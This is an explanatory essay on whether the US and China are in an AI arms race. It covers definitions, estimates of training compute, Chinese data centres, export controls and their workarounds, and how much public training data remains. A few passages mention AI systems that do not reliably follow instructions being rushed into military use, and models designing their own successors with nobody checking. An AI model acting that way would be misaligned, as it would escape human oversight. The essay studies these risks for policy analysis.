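# The arms race between states over AI training and data: standoff or rush to deployment

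## What is an arms race over AI training, and what forms could it take?

An arms race over AI training is a rivalry in which states build up the computing power and data needed to train the most capable AI models because their rivals are doing the same. The United States and China are the main rivals. Private companies do most of the building, but both governments now treat AI training as a matter of national power.

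Such a rivalry could become a long, tense standoff, in which both sides keep building but hold back from the most dangerous steps. It could also become a race to deployment, in which each side deploys AI systems before it believes they are safe because it fears coming second. The two can look much the same to outsiders for years.

### Training, inference and deployment

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers train the model by having it predict the next piece of a text, measuring how wrong the prediction was, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of these predictions, the model can work competently with language, computer code and much else. In a later stage, developers give it tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming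 jobs, and reinforce whatever behaviour led to success.

Training an AI model requires data and compute. The data are the text, code, images and worked tasks from which the model learns. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which adds or multiplies two numbers. The largest training runs need many thousands of specialised chips working together in data centres for weeks or months.

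Running a trained model to do work is called inference, and it uses the same chips as training. Once training ends, a state that has gathered chips to train a model can use them to run a great many copies of it.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time, so last year's frontier model may no longer be one today.

Deploying a model means putting it to use, which can happen in three ways. A company can release it to the public, either as a paid service or as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A military or ministry can use it. The laboratory that made it can also use it internally for AI research, including research on the model's own successor. Outsiders see little trace of internal use. A laboratory could withhold a model from the public out of caution while using thousands of copies to design the next one, so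 a government that promised not to deploy a model would have to specify which kind of deployment it meant.

### What makes a build-up an arms race

An arms race is a build-up between rivals in which each side builds because the other does, and would slow down if the other stopped. Two states can both buy weapons without being in an arms race, since armies replace old equipment in any case and a ministry may order ships to please a shipbuilder.

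The political scientist Michael Wallace defined an arms race in measurable terms in 1979, and *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) applied his definition to AI. Under this definition, military spending must grow abnormally fast in two or more countries at once, because of their rivalry and not because of unrelated domestic causes. The countries must also be roughly comparable in strength, with foreign and defence policies that depend heavily on each other. Wallace took growth of 4 to 5 percent a year, after inflation, as the historical norm. In an arms race, growth exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25 percent.

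The usual explanation for why states enter such a race is the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself make another less secure and prompt it to respond. The classic treatment is Jervis (1978), *Cooperation under the security dilemma*. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, summarises Jervis as arguing that states whose basic goals are compatible can still end up in competition and even at war. Scharre gives the example of Germany, which took up chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on them. The result was more suffering on both sides and no great military advantage for either.

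Jervis found that the dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack, and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. A line of forts alarms the neighbours less than a column of tanks, because forts can't be used to invade. The purpose of AI training is harder to see from outside. A hall of chips that trains a medical model could train a hacking model with the same buildings and electricity, and a rival studying satellite photographs would see little difference.

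Glaser has argued that a state may be right to arm even when it knows its competitor will arm in response, but that in other situations it would do better with restraint or arms control.

Another idea from nuclear strategy is the second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Nuclear deterrence rests on it. Albert Wohlstetter's 1958 RAND paper, *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, explained why this ability matters more than the size of an arsenal. Wohlstetter complained that people had confused deterrence with matching the enemy's weapons. But one outmoded bomb from an obsolete aircraft might destroy many modern jets and missiles, so a state could match its rival plane for plane and still be unable to retaliate.

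A state can wait in a crisis if it trusts that it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack, but otherwise it has a reason to strike first. It is an open question whether anything could make waiting similarly safe in AI. Equal numbers of chips would not be enough on their own if the side that finished training first could then stop the other from finishing.

### Does the term fit AI?

Politicians use the term freely. US Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, for example, said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Ryan Hass played a clip of the remark in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, then asked whether a race was the right way to describe the competition.

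*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that researchers tend not to count AI competition as a whole as an arms race. The main reason, for which Hatz cites Matthijs Maas, is that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, rather than a particular weapon. Scharre compares it to electricity and the internal combustion engine. Technologies like these shift the balance of power indirectly. Between 1830 and 1890, Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, more than doubled their output per head, while Russia's grew by 7 percent. That gap greatly affected their relative power, but it is not usually called an arms race.

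Scharre cited an estimate that the American military spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7 percent of its budget. Private companies spent far more, but mostly not on weapons, which in Scharre's view makes the word "arms" even harder to defend. Modernising a state's forces with a new technology is not an arms race either, even when the state has a competitor in mind. Two armies may both buy computers because computers are useful. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre puts AI at about 1 percent of the American defence budget and prefers the term "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the military whose culture can absorb the technology.

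These spending figures are out of date. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) gives the Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2027. It includes $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure, part of it for a "strategic training core", $2.9 billion for other AI projects, and $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them. Without the drones, the request for AI is $48.9 billion, or 3.4 percent of the $1.45 trillion total. The AI amount is nearly ten times the 2020 figure, which means growth of close to 40 percent a year. The request would also raise the total defence budget by 44 percent in a single year. It would easily meet the American half of Wallace's test.

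The tenfold rise compares unlike things, because the 2020 estimate covered only research and development, whereas most of the new request is for infrastructure. The money may also never arrive. All of it is in a $350 billion supplement that Congress had not passed by mid-November 2026, when Rainey (2026), in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, reported that the full request looked unlikely to pass. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the committee's bill, lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, about a ninth of what the department requested.

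Wallace required abnormal growth on both sides at once, and the published figures do not show it for China. AFP's *China raises defence budget by 7% for 2026* (2026) reports that China's official defence budget rose by 7 percent in 2026, to about $277 billion. It was the eleventh consecutive year of single-digit growth, according to Nishanth P and Sankar's *China announces defence budget increase of 7%*. A fast-growing AI programme could still be hidden within an official total that grows slowly.

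The American increase also has causes other than Chinese AI. The Department of War bases the drone programme on lessons from recent conflicts. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, discusses low munitions stocks at length and lists Russia, Iran and North Korea as adversaries alongside China. It also puts the recommended defence budget at 3.22 percent of national output, well below the Cold War average. There was therefore still no AI arms race by Wallace's standard in late 2026, although Washington had requested the money to take part in one.

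That verdict covers AI as a whole, but two parts of the competition come closer to the definition of an arms race. Military AI is the less disputed of the two. Several of the scholars in Hatz's review, including Maas and Scharre, accept that a wider technology race could contain an arms race in military applications. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, say that arms-race dynamics are already observable, citing the spread of battle-tested AI capabilities and a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange knowledge. This is suggestive, but an arms race requires rivals who build against each other, and these states are sharing lessons as partners.

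The training of frontier models is the harder case because the costs of the largest training runs appear in companies' accounts rather than defence budgets. States paid for battleships and missiles, so Wallace could look for a race in their military spending. But a government can buy or commandeer a finished AI model, and the same model that drafts contracts can search a rival's networks for weaknesses. A test based on military spending will miss this kind of build-up even if each side is plainly reacting to the other. Scharre's point about private money still holds for the word "arms", but it is less reassuring about the danger, because rivals are alarmed by what a model can do, regardless of who paid for it.

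Critics also dispute the word "race". In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) object that AI competition, unlike a race, has no finish line. They argue that a leader's methods soon leak to its followers, so only conquest would make a lead permanent. This is a good objection to comparisons with the space race. It is a weaker objection to "arms race" as scholars of war use the term, since the naval and nuclear races had no finish line either.

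Their more troubling claim is that talk of a race can create one. Each government takes the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent and invests more, which then seems to confirm the other's fears. Scharre had already argued in 2021 that governments should avoid claiming that there is an AI arms race, because the claim encourages others to take shortcuts on testing.

The term "arms race" is worth keeping only for the build-up of chips and data for frontier models, and the military use of those models, to the extent that governments are responding to each other. It misdescribes AI as a whole. How far China is responding to other governments is an empirical question. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* contrasts several Chinese races with an American obsession with artificial general intelligence (AI that equals people at most mental work).

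### Standoff and race to deployment

A standoff is a lasting rivalry in which both sides keep building but hold back from the most dangerous steps because each expects the other to respond. This makes it different from a pause or disarmament. A state that holds back only because its engineers are not ready is not in a standoff, and it may take those steps once they are ready.

In a standoff, both states would keep building data centres and training frontier models, but neither would take certain steps open to it, such as giving a model control of weapons or letting it design its successor with nobody checking the work. A state that learned its rival had trained a stronger model would spy more, order more chips and perhaps send a stern message through diplomats, but it would still finish its safety tests.

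In a race to deployment, each side puts systems to use before it believes they are safe, because it fears being second. A government that deploys an unsafe system because it wrongly believes it to be safe has made an error, possibly a deadly one, but fear of a rival did not push it to do so. The data centres might be identical to those in a standoff, but each side holds back less and shortens its tests when it gets bad news about its rival. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, quoted by Arbel and Tokson, came close to stating the principle behind such a race: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means, roughly, that an AI system does what people intend.) Later changes to the test schedule would be better evidence of a race than the statement itself.

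Even a shortened schedule proves little by itself about an arms race, because organisations can rush without a rival. Scharre describes the development of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under time pressure, the programme carried out 33 of 103 planned tests of one dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager cited a funding deadline.

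Commercial competition also produces rushed releases. Profit drives the leading AI companies, and CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* treats revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of their success. A company that falls behind loses customers, but it doesn't have to fear that its competitor will disable the power grid. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* distinguishes an arms race, which is dominated by secrecy and denial, from an innovation race, which can have many winners, and a platform race, which depends on whose products people adopt. By that measure, companies that publish their methods and sell to anyone who will pay are competing commercially, and the competition becomes an arms race once governments classify the research and try to keep chips from the other side. Commercial and security motives also mix, and Arbel and Tokson suspect that some laboratories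 use the race with China as an excuse for neglecting safety when they would have neglected it anyway.

Open war differs from both a standoff and a race to deployment because states are responding to what a rival is already doing, not what it might do. Russia and Ukraine, for example, are trying to win current battles with drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Kempkey and colleagues think the time pressure and scarcity of war could favour hasty deployment of unsafe AI, though they call this pathway highly conditional, since armies also want weapons that behave predictably.

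A standoff and a rush to deployment are hard to tell apart, as an invented case shows. Suppose that a country called Arden finishes a data centre with 400,000 chips, and its rival Belmar sees the building on satellite photographs and orders the same number. In a standoff, Arden then trains a model that is very good at breaking into computers but does not reliably follow instructions. Its ministers keep the model off military networks and away from research on its successor, because they expect Belmar to drop its precautions as soon as it learns that Arden has dropped its own. Belmar has a similar model and reasons the same way. In a rush to deployment, Arden's spies report that Belmar is six weeks from giving such a model to its generals, so Arden's ministers cancel the remaining tests and give their own model to the military first.

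The satellite photographs, chip orders and electricity bills are the same in both versions. The versions differ in what the chips are running, who may use the results and what Arden's ministers believe about Belmar, and very little of that is visible from orbit. Arden can also switch from one version to the other without building anything, because the chips that trained the model can run copies of it the next day.

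Jervis used the Prisoner's Dilemma to analyze choices like Arden's. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Rivals are more likely to hold back when betrayal gains little and being betrayed does little harm, when joint restraint brings large benefits and joint betrayal is ruinous, and when each expects the other to hold back too.

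Whether Arden rushes or waits depends on four things. The first is how much a lead is worth. If a six-week lead brought lasting dominance, waiting would be hard to defend, but if Belmar could catch up by spring, Arden would lose little by waiting. The second is the size of the gap between the two countries and how well each can see it, because ministers who cannot measure a gap will tend to assume the worst. The third is how dangerous the systems are. Greater danger means rushing could do more harm, but this restrains only a government that believes in the danger. The fourth is each side's ability to check what the other is doing and respond in time. If Arden can do neither, its ministers have only Belmar's word that the model is still in testing.

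## How does computing power become an advantage, and who has it?

A government that wants to know how it compares with a rival can start by counting the rival's chips and working out how much training they could do. The estimate needs four numbers:

*training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization × time*

Peak speed is the rate the manufacturer advertises, in FLOP per second. Utilization is the share of that rate that a real training run achieves. It is often below half, because chips are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory or other chips.

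As an illustration, take 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts still use as a yardstick. At 40 percent utilization over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they perform

*100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP.*

A site with 7 percent of that capacity would need about three and a half years for the same run, and by then the model would be three years behind the frontier.

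A second estimate starts from the model:

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about two calculations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. A model with one trillion parameters that trained on 52 trillion tokens would therefore have used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the same as the run above. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in this calculation. The formula leaves out much of the computation in the later stage of training, when the model practises on tasks, because a lot of that computation goes into generating attempts.

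Running the trained model on the same chips takes only about two calculations per parameter for each token. Even if utilization fell to 10 percent because inference puts more strain on memory, the 100,000 chips could still produce about 5 million tokens a second with the trillion-parameter model. That is enough for 100,000 copies to each write 50 tokens a second, much faster than a person types. A state with several such sites could train one model while running another, and have chips left over for experiments that speed up research.

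A country short of chips can still produce a strong model if its government or a company concentrates chips on that one model, but this leaves fewer for running it or trying out ideas for the next. Export controls have more trouble stopping a single training run than holding back an entire ecosystem, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025).

### How large is the American lead?

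The most detailed public comparison covers two sites. Cottier and Bye (2026) work with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, they estimated the capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia largely from its cooling equipment. Chips turn electricity into heat, so a building's cooling units give a good idea of how much power its computers can draw.

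Satellite photographs showed four buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Another zone had nearly identical buildings but few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye left it out. Water vapour above one tower and the blurred traces of moving fans suggested that buildings were in use, although one of the four had not yet started operating. Cottier and Bye then matched the buildings' opening dates to Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months for installation, and estimated about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones.

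To compare these with American chips, they converted everything into H100-equivalents. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, this means dividing a chip's peak speed by that of an H100. A 910C counts as about 0.76, and Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 as about 2.5. Horinger came to 81,000 H100-equivalents, enough to do the illustrative run in under four months. Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity, so Horinger would need three and a half years to match 90 days' work there.

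Cottier and Bye's 90 percent range runs from 36,000, less than half their central estimate, to 141,000, well above it. Even at the top of that range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power. Assuming equal utilization is also generous to Horinger, because Epoch AI has described the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

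National totals are less certain. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, puts the American advantage in AI compute at about 9 to 1. In November 2026 the writer Dan Wang put it at roughly 7 to 1 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. A year earlier, *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cited Epoch AI figures of about 70 percent of the world's AI compute for the United States and 15 percent for China, or roughly 5 to 1. It also cited a RAND estimate that the gap in clusters of high-performance chips could be 10 to 1.

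These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. RAND's figure covers only clusters suited to heavy work. China's official total, 788 exaflops in June 2025, would equal nearly 800,000 H100s, but we can't tell from that total how many of the chips are in clusters large enough to train a frontier model.

Other estimates compare how much compute each side is adding rather than how much it already has. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Nvidia to produce roughly 25 times as much compute as Huawei. That gap is far wider than the one between the United States and China, because China has also bought, smuggled and rented American chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated how much new compute each country would gain in 2026 under different export policies. With no American exports and no smuggling,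 the United States would gain 31 times as much as China. If Washington approved exports of the B30A, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, the United States would gain less than four times as much. Under the most permissive policy, China would gain slightly more than the United States.

The biggest complication is that Chinese firms can rent chips in data centres abroad, which an estimate of the chips inside China will leave out. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts this remote access at one million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Cottier and Bye's figures imply that all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by March 2026 come to only about 690,000 H100-equivalents. If both numbers are about right, Chinese firms were getting more compute from data centres abroad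 than from Huawei's main AI chip.

A national ratio can also misrepresent the gap between the laboratories that do the training. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. A top American laboratory must therefore hold a smaller share of its country's compute than a Chinese one does. China has tried to concentrate its resources further. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a national network, launched in 2022, that pools computing power across the country somewhat as a grid pools electricity. The network can put idle chips to use, but it helps much less with a training run, because the chips must exchange data constantly.

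### China's electricity and its shortage of chips

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares China with the G7 countries and their partners at each layer of the AI industry. It rates China dominant in critical raw materials and ahead in energy, and the G7 and its partners dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes China's expansion of its power generation, which includes a floating wind platform as tall as a 73-storey building. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, has warned that permits and regulation threaten to hold back the electricity supply for large data centres in the United States.

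Cheap electricity can make up for inefficient chips. If a Huawei chip needs twice the power to do the same work, a country with power to spare can supply it. But the country still needs the chips, and spare electricity doesn't help produce them.

One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast chips that sit next to the processor and keep it supplied with data. Epoch AI expects China's growing production to narrow Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to 11-fold by 2028. Over the same period, however, Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would have about as much as Nvidia but still produce only about 11 percent as much compute. Huawei's long-term plan is to stack its circuits vertically, but the first Ascend chip built that way is not due until 2030.

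Chinese companies are more optimistic. A Huawei executive said in 2025 that domestic firms had largely overcome the American curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a more specific claim by Meituan, a delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. This is feasible if the chips matched the 910C, since 90 days at 30 percent utilization would then yield about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train a trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also found Chinese chips running popular models and starting to train them. Chinese chips can therefore probably train large models already, but the executive's broader claim is much harder to reconcile with Huawei's output.

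Spending widens the gap further. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in one year, according to Brookings.

### Export controls and the ways around them

According to CNAS, the United States restricted China's access to chipmaking equipment as early as 2019 and to AI chips from 2022. It tightened the chip rules in each of the next three years. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* lists three aims: to cut China off from advanced AI chips, to stop it from obtaining or making substitutes, and to protect American companies' revenue by letting them sell weaker chips. The last aim partly conflicts with the others, because a large number of weaker chips still provides a lot of compute. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs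 export controls for the Commerce Department, extended them to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment.

Washington then loosened one of these restrictions. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in return for a 25 percent fee to the government, and a January 2026 rule put this into effect, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. Officials had previously refused such sales by default, but now consider them case by case. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the conditions include independent testing in the United States and proof that American buyers have enough chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

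Chinese companies also have ways around the controls. A smuggler can order servers through a company in a third country and forward them to China. A Chinese firm can also buy chips through a foreign subsidiary, and Quartz (2026) reports that such purchases in places like Malaysia may have included Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. This second route appeared in May 2025, when Washington said it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip exports. A year later the Bureau issued guidance saying that these subsidiaries had needed licences since 2023.

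Renting chips abroad was simpler still, because they never had to enter China. A company in Shanghai could send its data to Johor, train a model there and download the parameters. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, came under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department delayed for months before adding Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026).

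A week earlier, on 16 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security had filed a rule to restrict the rental of advanced chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply these chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the site will provide a significant amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already served such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. The Bureau will decide applications case by case, so the rule does not ban this supply outright.

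Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. A chip like those in the opening example, which performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, scores 16,000, so the limit is about 750 such chips. They would need about 33 years to complete the illustrative run. The rule counts linked data centres together, so splitting the work among them doesn't avoid the limit.

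The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for shoppers or videos for social media users, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat. This exemption may be awkward to police, because the same chips can also train models and someone has to check how they are used.

The rule also covers foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. A foundry must generally presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless it can show that it is not. The November rule removes some of the ways to show this when the designer is from a restricted country. Without that change, a Chinese company could design its own AI chip and have a foundry elsewhere make it.

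Chinese models can still run on American hardware. If a Chinese laboratory releases an open-weight model, customers abroad can run it on whatever chips they have, so the laboratory gets users around the world without needing chips to serve them. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American infrastructure abroad helps these models spread.

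China's strongest means of retaliation is to restrict materials at the start of the supply chain. On 9 October 2025 it announced restrictions on exports of rare earths, a group of metals with many uses in electronics, and of the permanent magnets that contain them. Ten days earlier, Washington had extended its trade restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Both governments suspended their measures after Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea (Blank Rome, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set the American suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless the bureau extended it.

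During that year, each government had a measure that could hurt the other but did not use it. This resembles a standoff, but over trade rather than the use of AI. The threat also seems to have a lasting effect, since Rhodium Group expects fear of Chinese retaliation to keep Washington from fully committing to tight controls.

### The states that supply and host the hardware

Neither the United States nor China can make frontier chips alone. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the most advanced ones, so any war over Taiwan would threaten American training too. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* credits firms in Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea with much of the decisive advantage in chipmaking machinery and factories. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of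 the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it doesn't ship them to China, as PhoneArena's *U.S. announces new export controls against China's chip industry* reports.

American controls depend on these states' cooperation, or at least their compliance. Washington claims authority over many foreign-made products that contain or rely on American technology, which gives it leverage over a factory in Taiwan. But if the Dutch or Japanese government let its companies sell China their best chipmaking machines, that could help Chinese chip production more than smuggling could.

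Host countries have less bargaining power, because others can build data centres too. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau considers likely points of diversion, but it exempts American companies that report their shipments. The Bureau also warns that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export system. Malaysia can therefore keep hosting American cloud companies, but it risks losing Chinese tenants and local operators who can't get licences.

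A single US export licence can give a small Gulf ally as much compute as one of China's largest data centres. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each, according to Global Trade Alert's *Commerce Department authorizes advanced chip exports to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025). At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, either full purchase would come to about 87,500, slightly more than the Horinger data centre in China.

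### Do controls preserve the lead or speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Those who favour controls argue that China cannot soon replace what it loses. RAND holds that the controls, though poorly enforced, have slowed China substantially by imposing costs. On this view, the lead matters most just before AI begins to speed up its own development. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many security hawks believe the United States has limited time to use its advantage in compute. They add that Washington can slow its own laboratories for safety's sake only if China slows too.

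Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, and others answer that tighter controls push China towards self-reliance. Chinese companies have little reason to put up with Huawei's software while they can buy or rent Nvidia chips. Without that access, they would have to help fix the software, and Huawei would gain guaranteed customers. Tighter controls would also end China's dependence on American chips, which gives Beijing a reason for restraint because a crisis could cut off the supply.

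Rhodium Group compared the chips installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms and estimated the gap under two policies. In the first, Trump takes a transactional approach and has Chinese firms rent compute through large American cloud companies. In the second, Washington enforces controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
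|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7× | 5× | 3× |
| Tight controls | 12× | 17× | 5× |

If American compute is the same with or without tight controls, the controls would reduce Chinese firms' compute in 2027 by about two-fifths. The effect by 2030 depends heavily on how fast China's factories increase production. Critics argue that tight controls speed this up by pushing China toward self-reliance. Even if they are right, and production grows fast under tight controls and slowly without them, these figures put the American lead in 2030 at fivefold under either policy. Tight controls would still give the United States a much wider lead in 2027.

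But the fivefold gap under the transactional policy would be more useful to Washington than the one under tight controls. Under the transactional policy, part of China's compute would sit in American-run data centres, where Washington could cut it off. Under tight controls, China would own nearly all of its compute and have an industry able to make more. The better argument against controls is therefore that they reduce American leverage, and it grows stronger after 2030, the last year the scenarios cover.

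That case is weak because dependence restrains Beijing only if Beijing is willing to stay dependent, and it is already trying to do without American chips. Each new American restriction gives it more reason to try, as does each reminder that Washington could impose one. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by late November 2026, Washington and the American laboratories were acting at the same time against smuggling, renting and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Huawei had become central to China's AI effort. After that month, any Chinese planner would find it hard to believe a promise of continued access. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies, in which Beijing keeps building its own industry and Washington gets the full benefit of neither policy.

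### Why chips are easier to count than anything else

A hundred thousand chips are harder to move or hide than a trained model's parameters, which someone can carry out of a laboratory on a few storage drives, or a training method, which a departing researcher can remember. A handful of companies make the chips and keep sales records. The chips also need buildings, power lines and cooling towers, which take months or years to build and are visible in satellite images.

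A state that can count its rival's chips can estimate the most that rival could train, which helps sustain a standoff. At 40 percent utilization, the chips estimated to be at Horinger could perform about 10^27 FLOP in a year. If Chinese officials announced that the site would finish a run ten times that size by spring, American analysts could dismiss the claim. Without such an estimate, ministers have to take every rumour of a breakthrough seriously. Construction is also slow, so a government that sees a rival building a new site has time to respond without cancelling its own safety tests.

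Rented cloud compute is the largest gap in the limits on China's access to computing power. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that researchers have a reasonable idea of how many physical chips China makes and acquires, but not of how much compute it uses through the cloud. Providers that track this figure do not publish it or, apparently, share it with the US government. ChinaTalk has called for rules that make providers identify their customers. The November rule partly does this by requiring data centres to investigate who owns and controls the companies they serve.

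Export controls can also make chips harder to count. Legal sales leave invoices, while smugglers try to leave no record, and chips scattered through ordinary server halls lack the cooling towers that revealed Horinger. When Washington blocks a legal purchase, it may reduce China's compute but also lose track of some of what remains. Even a perfect count of chips would not show what they are being used for.

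## What do states compete for when they compete for data?

In the late 2010s, many people expected data to decide the AI contest between the United States and China. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who had run Google's business in China, made the best-known case for this view in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. If data was the new oil, Lee said, China was the new Saudi Arabia. China's apps collected more data on their users, and privacy law restricted them less. Lee also thought that AI now needed diligent engineers with plenty of data more than it needed brilliant researchers.

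The argument suited the AI of its day. A shopping app learns what to recommend from records of what shoppers buy, so the company with the most customers has an advantage. Even then, Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding objected in *Foreign Affairs* that Lee overrated how widely Chinese data could be used. Records of lunch orders in Chengdu, for example, are mostly useful for predicting what people there will order.

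Language models then changed which data mattered. They learn mostly from text, and a laboratory in a small country can download the public web as easily as one in a large country. More than two-fifths of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many laboratories use, is in English, and only about a twentieth is in Chinese. That gives the United States no great advantage, because Chinese laboratories download the English pages too. Websites can block the programs that collect their text, but neither government can do much to keep public text from the other country.

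### How much text is left?

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the best way to spend a fixed amount of compute. They found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute depends on the product of the two, so each grows with its square root:

*best number of training tokens ∝ √(training compute)*

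With a hundred times the compute, a developer should therefore use ten times the data. By this rule, the earlier example run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP should train a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 32 trillion tokens.

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate adjusts for poor quality and for the benefit of training on good text more than once. Under the square-root rule, that much text would be enough for a training run of about 3 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly 90 times the example above. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

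Laboratories no longer follow the rule closely. It gives the best model for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model. A company that expects billions of requests therefore saves money by training a smaller model for longer. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter, which is much more text than the rule implies for a model of that size.

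Laboratories can use more compute for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises on tasks, without finding more human text. They also train on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. Collections of synthetic data have grown quickly. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, part of a course on the later stages of training, Stanford's Alpaca had about 10 million tokens in 2023, and OpenThoughts 3 had about 10 billion in 2025.

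### Data that governments can open or close

Publishers own many of the best books, newspapers and journals and can refuse access or charge for it. A government can help its own laboratories by changing copyright law. Japan did this in 2018 with an exception that covers commercial data analysis, and Singapore followed in 2021. The European Union's 2019 directive allows commercial text mining unless the copyright owner opts out.

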